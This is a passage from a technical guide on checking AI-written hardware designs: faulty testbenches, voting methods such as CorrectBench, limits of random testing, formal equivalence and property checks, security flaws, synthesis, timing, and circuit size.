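4. If the harness is at fault, the engineer corrects it and gives it a new version number and a new list of file hashes. The new version must accept a known correct design and reject the negative controls, and its kill rate should not fall without a good explanation.
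5. The engineer reruns all earlier submissions on the new version, including those that passed.

The objection itself can be very short:

```text
Harness version:  3
Input:            a = 200, b = 56
Expected output:  0
Design output:    255
Specification:    "Sums above 255 give 255."
```

The last step matters because a faulty test can accept wrong designs as well as reject correct ones. An adder that outputs 0 for 200 + 56 passed version 3, and only a rerun will show that it is wrong. Rerunning the failed designs can also identify correct ones that the old version rejected.

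The decision in step 3 determines who has to act.

| What is at fault | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The design | The adder wraps | The agent repairs it |
| The harness | The table lists 0 for 200 + 56 | The engineer issues a new version |
| The specification | It does not say whether a reset waits for the clock | Its owner chooses, and the engineer updates the harness to match |
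| The tools | The simulator rejects a valid language feature | The engineer changes the simulator or its settings |

Wang and colleagues automate much of this work for benchmarks. Their system runs several models on every problem and collects the failures that many of them share. An agent compares a failed design with the reference code, checks the design against the written description, and looks for a conflict between the description and the testbench. If it finds one, another agent proposes a revised description. A reviewing agent checks that the revision keeps the basic meaning and does not reveal any of the reference code, and a human engineer approves the final change.

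An engineer on a real project should copy the separation of roles, but should correct the testbench to match the specification. Wang and colleagues allow the revised description to change the required behaviour slightly so that it agrees with the testbench. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where the aim is a consistent problem. In a real project, the specification states what the circuit must do, and changing it to suit a faulty test would turn a test error into a design error.

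Starting from shared failures also helps with hidden tests, because an agent cannot object to a case it has never seen. If several independently written designs fail the same hidden case, a person should check that case.

Disagreement between designs can also reveal an ambiguous specification. Li and colleagues had their system list the choices each specification left open and produce five varied designs per problem. For every ambiguous problem, at least two of the five behaved differently. For the contradictory problems, none of the five passed the testbench. Unreliable testbenches were harder to detect this way because nothing was wrong with the specification.

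### Letting models decide which side is wrong

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CorrectBench*, turned this idea into an automatic vote on whether a generated testbench is correct. A language model writes 20 designs from the specification, any of which may contain errors. The system runs the testbench on all of them and records which designs disagree with it in each scenario (a group of related inputs). It judges the testbench wrong if at least 70% of the designs disagree with it in the same scenario, but still accepts it if more than 25% match it in every scenario.

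The method relies on the designs making different mistakes. If they do, a scenario that most of them fail is more likely to contain a testbench error. The table applies the rule to the adder, assuming that all 20 designs agree with the testbench on every other pair.

| Listed output for 200 + 100 | Designs that saturate | Designs that wrap | Judgement on the testbench | Is the judgement right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
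| 44 | 17 | 3 | Wrong | Yes |
| 44 | 14 | 6 | Correct | No |
| 255 | 5 | 15 | Wrong | No |

In the second row, 70% of the designs disagree with the faulty testbench, but the six wrapping designs match it everywhere, so the exception applies. In the last row, most of the designs share a misreading, so the majority vote rejects a correct test.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,560 testbenches whose correctness they knew, and it judged 88.85% of them correctly. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% caught more faulty testbenches and gave similar overall accuracy, but it wrongly rejected more of the correct ones (7.7%).

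If the vote goes against a testbench, a language model tries to correct it, using the list of suspicious scenarios. After three failed corrections, the system starts again with a new testbench. After ten restarts, it stops and outputs the last testbench anyway, with the same "Pass" label as an approved one. Engineers using such a system should change this so that an unapproved testbench cannot enter the harness.

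In the full experiment with GPT-4o, 79.5% of the final testbenches accepted a correct design (86.7% for circuits without memory and 71.7% for circuits with it). About one testbench in five would still have led an agent to try to repair a correct design.

*PRO-V-R1* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) votes on the expected outputs instead. A language model writes five Python reference models, and the system selects the outputs they agree on most. A language model acting as a judge then checks these outputs and can correct individual values. All of this happens before the design runs, so the judge cannot adjust the expected values to fit the design. But like CorrectBench, the system uses its latest testbench if it runs out of attempts.

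The two papers measure the finished testbenches in similar ways. Each testbench must accept a correct design and then give the same verdicts as the benchmark's own testbench on ten mutants.

| System and model | Benchmark | Accepts the correct design | Right on at least 80% of mutants | Right on all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, GPT-4o | VerilogEval | 79.5% | 70.1% | Not reported |
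| CorrectBench, Qwen3-8B | VerilogEval | 25.6% | 23.7% | 21.8% |
| PRO-V-R1, trained from Qwen3-8B | VerilogEval | 57.7% | 44.2% | 34.0% |
| PRO-V-R1, trained from Qwen3-8B | RTLLM | 28.0% | 18.0% | 6.0% |

The row for GPT-4o comes from Qiu and colleagues, and the others from Zhao and colleagues, who used a later version of VerilogEval and different mutants. The results for CorrectBench suggest that the model matters at least as much as the voting method. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and PRO-V-R1 also had extra training. Without that training, the PRO-V method still did better than CorrectBench with the same model, producing testbenches that accepted the correct design in 39.1% of cases. PRO-V-R1 was also faster, taking 91 seconds per task on average, compared with 805 for CorrectBench, which has to generate 20 designs for each vote.

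Only the 11% figure directly measures how often a system misjudges a testbench. The table shows the quality of the final testbenches, which also depends on how well the model first wrote them. Both papers used models that are now old, and current ones would probably do better, although a stronger model can still misread an unclear sentence the same way 20 times.

These votes are therefore better suited to choosing which cases a person should examine first than to changing the expected outputs. Zheng and colleagues report that ConfiBench, a successor to CorrectBench, combines several testbenches and leaves out low-confidence scenarios, which raises the pass rate, especially for circuits with memory. But for the adder, the designs are most likely to disagree on overflow, so leaving out that scenario would end the disagreement and let the wrapping adder pass.

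## What a passing simulation leaves unproved

Even a sound testbench tests a design on only a sample of the inputs it will receive, and it does so on a simulated circuit. A design can therefore pass without any cheating by the agent and still be wrong, because no test triggered the fault or because the fault appears only in hardware.

### How likely random inputs are to find a fault

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction p of all inputs, and the testbench draws N inputs independently at random. Each input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of finding the fault is therefore:

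1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

| Fault | p | Random inputs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows on one input in a thousand | 0.001 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 8-bit adder that fails when the sum is exactly 256 | 0.0039 | 770 | 95% |
| Shows on one value of a 32-bit input | 0.00000000023 | 1,000,000 | 0.023% |

When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p inputs. For the fault in the last row, that is nearly 13 billion.

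The last row also applies to the faulty adder if its inputs are 32 bits wide. The adder fails only when the sum is exactly 2<sup>32</sup>, which happens for about one random pair in 4.3 billion. The mistake in the code is the same, but a million random pairs will almost certainly miss it. An engineer who thinks about the limit can find it with a single pair. The testbench can pick `a` at random and then choose `b` so that the sum is just below, exactly at or just above the limit.

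If N random inputs all pass, the formula also implies that the engineer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/N. After a million passes, that bound is three in a million. But a circuit that handles one input per cycle at 100 MHz handles 100 million per second. A fault that shows on one input in a billion would probably go undetected in the test and then occur about every ten seconds in use. The estimate also assumes that real inputs resemble the random ones, which they often don't.

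### Faults that depend on earlier events

In a circuit with memory, the output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Suppose the clocked adder also counts overflows in a 16-bit register and fails when the count wraps around to zero at the 65,536th overflow. A testbench that resets the circuit after every 1,000 additions will never find this fault, however many tests it runs.

Other faults appear only when several events coincide. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) describes one in a bridge between two on-chip buses. The bridge sent a transfer twice only when transfers arrived back to back, the receiving side requested a delay, and the bridge was sending single items. Two testbenches, one written by hand, missed the fault. A generated testbench found it because its plan required back-to-back transfers with delays and its checker counted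 the transfers on both sides.

If each of those three conditions held independently in one cycle out of 20, all three would coincide in one cycle out of 8,000, and a long random test would find the fault. But a testbench that always leaves a gap between transfers never creates the combination.

The signing fault in the first post-quantum cryptography project appeared only after the circuit had rejected several candidate signatures. Park and colleagues had run about 84,000 checks without a failure before a randomised test exposed it. After the repair, an eight-hour test that included 301,343 signings found no errors. If the signed messages were a fair random sample, the remaining failure rate is below about one signing in 100,000.

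### Wrong designs among 448 that passed

Measuring how often passing designs are wrong requires checking them by another method. *ChipArc* reports a November 2026 study that did this for 448 designs the ChipArc agents had written for CVDP, NVIDIA's benchmark of hardware design tasks. All 448 had passed the benchmark's tests. CVDP does not supply correct solutions, so the team checked the designs against four kinds of reference.

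| Task | Designs | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Improve existing code | 39 | The original code, whose behaviour must stay the same |
| Repair a bug in a large project | 46 | The project's own file, from before the benchmark inserted the bug |
| Any task with a second passing design | 23 | The second design |
| Modify or debug existing code | 119 | The original code, leaving out the behaviour that the task asked to change |

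Some designs belong to two groups, so 216 of the 448 had a reference. For most of these, a formal tool gave the design and its reference the same inputs, searching for any sequence that made their outputs differ within 20 clock cycles of a reset. The team then reproduced each difference in simulation and checked it against the specification. A design counted as wrong only if the specification allowed those inputs and defined the output at that moment.

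At least 31 of the 448 designs (7%) were wrong. Comparison with a reference exposed 28 of them, or 13% of the designs that had a reference. One of the less obscure faults was a "repair" that left the original bug in place, so a network receiver flagged every valid packet as an error.

The other three came from a simpler check. CVDP normally runs its tests once, so the team reran 399 designs with 40 random seeds each. One design, a stopwatch, failed on 21 of the 40 seeds and had passed the official run by luck. It would have passed five runs with fresh seeds only about 2% of the time.

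Most designs without a reference had only these reruns as a check, and the formal search stopped after 20 cycles, so the true number of wrong designs is probably higher. The 7% comes from one agent system on one benchmark and isn't an estimate for others.

The testbenches had missed these faults for ordinary reasons. Some held each input steady for several cycles, and some tested only one configuration of the design. Others recorded a mismatch in the log without failing. Six could not fail at all, including one that compared its Python model with itself. Overall, the testbenches caught 74% of inserted faults, compared with 93% for those of a second benchmark, ChipBench.

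The team then tried to turn the fault in each wrong design into a new test. They wrote a short input sequence that followed the specification and exposed the fault, and ran the reference on it to get the expected outputs. They kept the new test only if the reference passed all the tests and the wrong design passed the old ones but failed the new one. This worked for 22 of the 31 designs and for three more from a second run. The sequences were only 3 to 39 cycles long. One of the remaining faults needed about 90,000 cycles, more than the harness could apply.

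On CVDP's main set of 92 tasks, the new tests lowered ChipArc's average score from 88.7 to 87.3. Two rival systems lost about one task each. The tests came from ChipArc's mistakes, so they may miss mistakes that only the other systems make. This gap matters less to an engineer with a single project, who can turn any confirmed fault into a permanent test for later versions.

### Testbenches with a single assertion

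Testbenches for real chips can be weaker still. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) examined projects from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures small circuits from many contributors. The median testbench covered about 67% of its design, on a combined measure of the lines, branches, signals and states it exercised. The median project had one assertion, a statement that fails the test if a condition is false. Only about a quarter of projects had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

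Coverage shows that the test ran a piece of code, not that it checked the result. A testbench with full coverage and no assertions would accept any design whose simulation finishes. The number of assertions is a rough measure too, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values.

Ghorab and colleagues removed one module at a time and asked language models to rewrite it from the surrounding code. Of the rewritten modules that compiled, 95% to 97% passed the project's testbench. But even the best models wrote a module provably equivalent to the original in only 19% to 23% of attempts.

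To prove that two versions of a design always give the same outputs, a tool joins them in one circuit that raises a signal whenever their outputs differ. A solver must then show that no input can raise the signal. This takes far less time than trying every input. Testing all 2<sup>64</sup> input pairs of a 32-bit adder would take nearly 600 years at a billion pairs per second.

Circuits with memory are harder to check because the tool must also track their state from cycle to cycle. Ghorab and colleagues limited this part of the proof to 30 cycles and warn that it may miss later differences. It also assumes that both versions start from comparable reset states.

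Some of the modules that passed the tests but not the proof may still work, because a module can differ from the original only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends, or the tool can fail to prove a true equivalence. When the team first compared each original module with itself, their automatic script succeeded for only 1,114 of 3,062 modules, and they used only those. The gap is still large enough to matter, because a median of one assertion per project leaves much unchecked.

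An engineer without a trusted design can compare several generated designs with one another. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, did this with designs from four families of language models. For 19 specifications, the largest group of provably equivalent designs included all four families, and the shared behaviour was wrong for one of the 19. When they required agreement from only three families, it was wrong for 3 of 23. An equivalence proof shows that designs agree even on untested inputs, but they can still share a mistake.

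Agreement in simulation was less reliable. On the same designs, the four families were correct in 43% to 84% of the cases where they all agreed, depending on which model wrote the testbench.

### Security flaws behind correct outputs

A design can also be unsafe even if it answers every valid request correctly. In their second cryptography project, Park and colleagues found four flaws that the circuit had inherited from the first project, none of which had produced a wrong output in a known-answer test.

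Two of the bugs were in the signature verifier. A valid signature contains numbers that must stay within certain limits and a compact "hint" that must follow a fixed format. The standard requires a verifier to reject a signature that breaks either rule, but the circuit lacked some of the necessary checks. The stored tests never exposed this because only a malformed signature would trigger the missing checks.

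The other two flaws each let a hostile host computer recover a secret key. The card encrypts, or "wraps", the key before the host stores it, so the host should never learn it. In one flaw, the random-number generator and the wrapping circuit could use a shared hashing unit at the same time. In the other, the host could choose the nonce, a number that the encryption should use only once.

More known-answer tests with valid requests would not have found any of the four flaws. The engineer has to write down what must never happen, such as accepting a number outside its limit, and then build a test or a proof for it. For the verifier, this means sending malformed signatures and checking that it rejects them. For the custody flaws, it means examining signals inside the circuit, because the outputs look normal.

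### Asking an agent to review the code

Agents had found these flaws by reading and probing the code, so Park and colleagues tested how reliably a reviewing agent finds such flaws. Each session used a fresh instance of Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the RTL but not the project's notes. In some sessions the prompt named the part of the design containing the flaw, and in others the agent received the whole design.

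| Flaw | What the agent reviewed | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|---|
| The four known flaws | The affected part | 54 of 54 |
| Each known custody flaw | Whole design, plain request | 6 of 6 |
| Missing hint checks | Whole design, plain request | 3 of 6 |
| Numbers not checked against their limits | Whole design, plain request | 1 of 6 |
| New flaws planted in the verifier | The affected part | 20 of 20 |
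| New flaws planted in the custody circuit | The affected part | 3 of 20 |

The perfect score in the first row shows only that the model recognises these flaws when someone points it to the right place. The researchers chose the parts because they knew the flaws were there, and agents running the same model had found all four during the project. Even so, those flaws had gone unnoticed for the first 7 to 13 weeks of the second project.

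The agent often missed the two verifier flaws when it was given the whole design. With a longer prompt that described the threats and the design's claims, it found both flaws in all six sessions, but those claims also pointed towards the flawed parts. Reviewing one module at a time therefore seems sensible, as long as the reviews cover every module and the connections between them.

The planted flaws were small random edits, such as deleting one condition or reversing a comparison. The agent found every one in the verifier but missed most of those in the custody circuit. The team suggests that a changed condition may be harder to notice than a missing mechanism. Most of the verifier flaws were also next to a comment that stated the correct rule, while the custody flaws were at least 13 lines from the matching comment. The team didn't test either explanation.

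Reviews can also raise false alarms, as happened in 3 of 24 sessions on unaltered code. Each reported problem was real within the files under review, but a wrapper in another file prevented it. An approving review is useful extra evidence, but it can't replace a test or proof of a specific security rule.

### What the formal checks proved

To check the rule that the shared hashing unit must never have two users at once, Park and colleagues kept the code that controls access to the unit but replaced the surrounding circuits with unrestricted inputs. The tool could then check the rule against any behaviour of those circuits, including behaviour the real ones never show. If the rule holds under these conditions, it also holds in the real design.

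On the first card, the check found both circuits using the hashing unit in the third cycle after a reset. A simulation of the full code reproduced the fault. On the second card, two proof engines proved that the rule holds for any number of cycles. When the team removed one of the conditions that prevent simultaneous use, the proof failed, which confirmed that the check could detect the fault.

The proof covers only that rule. It does not show that the card leaks no secrets, or what data remains in the hashing unit when one user hands it to the next. The same agent wrote both the simplified model and the properties, so a person should read them before relying on the result.

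The team traced every signal that feeds the nonce. On the first card, one of those signals came from a register that the host controls. On the second card, the nonce comes only from the random-number generator, except when the card converts keys from an old format, which the team did not check.

These security checks also caught every planted custody flaw, including those that the reviewing agents missed. This result was guaranteed because the team had kept a planted flaw only if it passed the functional tests and failed a security check. One of the formal checks was new for the experiment. The comparison shows that once someone has written the right property, a proof can catch flaws that reviewers overlook, but it doesn't measure how often engineers think of the right property.

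*ChipArc* reports a formal check that found a fault nobody had planted. In an encryption circuit, the agent's controller waited for the start signal to fall before accepting another job. If a short new start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it. The benchmark's tests and 24 further tests missed this because they left several cycles between jobs. The formal tool found a failing sequence of twelve steps, and an eight-line change fixed the fault.

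A formal property can also pass without testing anything. For example, the rule for the clocked adder might be "whenever `out_valid` is 1, `y` is at least as large as `a`", where `a` is the matching input. An adder that never sets `out_valid` satisfies this rule. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) therefore accepts a design only if the tool also shows that the relevant situations can occur. This check rejects the adder that never sets `out_valid`, but not one that always outputs 255, which also satisfies the rule. Ruling out that design requires another property, such as `y` being equal to the sum whenever the sum fits.

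### From simulated code to a working circuit

A simulator runs the RTL as the agent wrote it. To make a physical circuit from that code, other tools have to synthesize it into gates, place the gates and route the wires between them. Any of these steps can fail, and some can change what the circuit does.

Verilog also contains features that work in simulation but have no hardware equivalent, such as a loop with no fixed number of repetitions. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) counted 41 failures caused by such unsupported constructs. The engineer can catch them early by running the synthesizer on every submission, preferably for the intended chip. In *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), a group of designs that passed simulation all built for one family of FPGAs, but only 47% built for another.

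A design can also pass synthesis and fail later. In *FPGAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote C++ code that a tool converts into an FPGA circuit. In one program, the agent set the tool to run all iterations of every loop at once and to start new work in each clock cycle. The program passed simulation, but it needed so many long connections that the tools could not route them.

Other programs built successfully but gave wrong answers on the board. With the smallest model, Wang and colleagues counted ten of 78 tasks in which the output was right in simulation but wrong in hardware. They attribute this mainly to differences between how ordinary C++ and the FPGA handle memory. After they added examples of such errors to the prompt, only one case remained. Building the FPGA file for a board test took three to five hours, compared with tens of minutes for the earlier checks, so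 the team used those checks to screen each program and built it only once.

Park and colleagues had similar problems in both cryptography projects. In the second, a table of constants contained only zeros because the build did not include the file with its values. Simulation loaded the file correctly, and every build met its timing requirements. The team found the fault about three and a half weeks later, when only four of the six operations gave correct results on the board. They then added a check after synthesis that every such table contains data. Another build met timing on every clock but returned no output, which a test on the board revealed within a day.

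In the first project, the circuit passed simulation in Icarus Verilog but behaved differently on the FPGA because the synthesizer had silently dropped one of several writes to a memory. In the board tests, about one mixed operation in 20 left the connection to the card stuck, but this went unnoticed for weeks because the test program recovered by itself and carried on. A harness that recovers from faults should still count each recovery as a failure.

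### Timing and clock crossings

An ordinary RTL simulation treats logic as if it took no time. In a real chip, a signal has to pass through the gates between two registers and settle before the next clock tick. At 100 MHz it has 10 nanoseconds. If it needs 12, the second register may store the wrong value even though the logic is correct.

Static timing analysis checks whether signals arrive in time, without running any tests. It adds up the delays along each path and subtracts the total from the time available. The result is the slack, and a negative slack means the signal is too slow. ChipArc's first encryption circuit passed its simulation tests but had a slack of −13.69 nanoseconds for a 2-nanosecond clock. It could run at only about 49 MHz. After many rounds of optimisation, a version that passed the same tests reached about 680 MHz.

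When a signal passes between parts of a chip with unrelated clocks, it can change at the exact moment a register reads it. The register may then hover between 0 and 1 for a short time, which is called metastability. *Full Flow Clock Domain Crossing from Source to Si* describes this as the fundamental problem of such crossings. Metastability doesn't appear in an RTL simulation, because the simulation gives the register a definite value at once.

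The standard way to carry a single bit between clock domains is to pass it through two registers in a row. According to *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025), the first register has one clock cycle to settle before the second reads it. This makes failures rare but does not eliminate them, so engineers estimate the average time between failures.

Two registers per bit are not enough for a number with several bits. When a counter goes from 7 to 8, its bits change from 0111 to 1000. If they arrive in different cycles, the receiver can briefly read 15 or 0. The design needs a way to transfer the whole number safely. More ordinary test inputs will not help, so the engineer needs a tool that finds every crossing and checks how the design handles it.

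### Correct, but nearly six times larger

Even a proof of equivalence doesn't measure a circuit's size or power use. In *GRADE-RTL*, Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026) synthesized generated designs that had passed an equivalence check against a trusted version. One was a PID controller, a circuit that can, for example, keep a motor at a target speed.

| Version | Cells | Area (µm²) | Power (mW) | Slack at 100 MHz (ns) |
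|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted design | 1,176 | 4,828 | 0.424 | 6.70 |
| RTLCoder | 899 | 4,329 | 0.138 | 6.76 |
| Claude | 6,794 | 27,382 | 1.284 | 6.76 |

All three behave identically and meet the timing target, but Claude's version has 5.7 times the area of the trusted one and uses three times the power. RTLCoder, a smaller model trained on Verilog, produced the most efficient version. Claude did better on other designs, such as a serial-port circuit slightly smaller than the trusted one. Susan and colleagues ran each model once per design, so these results are examples and not a ranking. If a project limits area or power, the harness should measure it and fail designs that exceed the limit.

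### What each check adds

| Check | What it adds | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL simulation | Shows the behaviour on chosen inputs | Low for small designs | The inputs reach the fault, and the expected outputs are right |
| Equivalence checking | Covers all inputs, or all sequences up to a stated length | Needs a trusted design and may not finish on a large one | The trusted design is right, and both start from matching states |
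| Formal properties | Proves that a rule holds, even in situations nobody thought to test | Someone has to write the rules and often simplify the design | The rules and any limits on the inputs are right |
| Gate-level simulation | Runs tests on the synthesizer's gates, which can expose lost data or missing logic | Much slower than RTL simulation | The inputs and expected outputs are right, as in RTL simulation |
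| Timing analysis | Checks all the paths covered by the clock definitions | Needs a synthesized design, and a routed one for final figures | The clock definitions are right, and another check covers unrelated clocks |
| Board test | Exercises the real chip and its connections | Hours for each build, plus time in the laboratory | This board and these conditions represent normal use |

The engineer can run the quick checks on every submission and save the slow ones for designs that pass. ChipArc orders its checks roughly this way and stops at the first failure. If the formal tool's result is inconclusive, the design does not pass.

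A project doesn't always need every check on the list. The 8-bit adder without a clock has only 65,536 input pairs, so simulating all of them establishes its behaviour as conclusively as a proof would. The adder still needs synthesis and timing checks before it goes into a chip. For a cryptographic card that holds secret keys, the formal and board checks are worth the effort.

### When the specification is wrong

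Every check in the table can pass even when the specification is wrong, because the design, the reference model and the properties may all be based on the same mistaken requirement.

Such errors occur even in carefully documented projects. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model wrote properties from the documentation of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The formal check rejected 86 of the 167 properties it received as false positives because they also failed on the reference design, which had none of the study's planted bugs. Most of these false positives came from real contradictions between the documentation and the RTL.

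In one of these cases, the documentation describes a random-number generator that confirms a request after software has consumed all the random data, but the RTL confirms it as soon as the data exists. The formal tool can prove that the two disagree, but it can't determine which behaviour the designers wanted. If an agent had written new RTL from the documentation, the properties would have passed whether or not the documentation was right.

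The same can happen with the adder if someone writes "wrapping" in the specification for an audio circuit that needs saturation. The wrapping adder then matches its reference model on all 65,536 input pairs, satisfies every property, meets timing and works as specified on the board, but it distorts loud sounds. Someone who knows what the circuit is for has to read the specification or listen to the output to catch the mistake.
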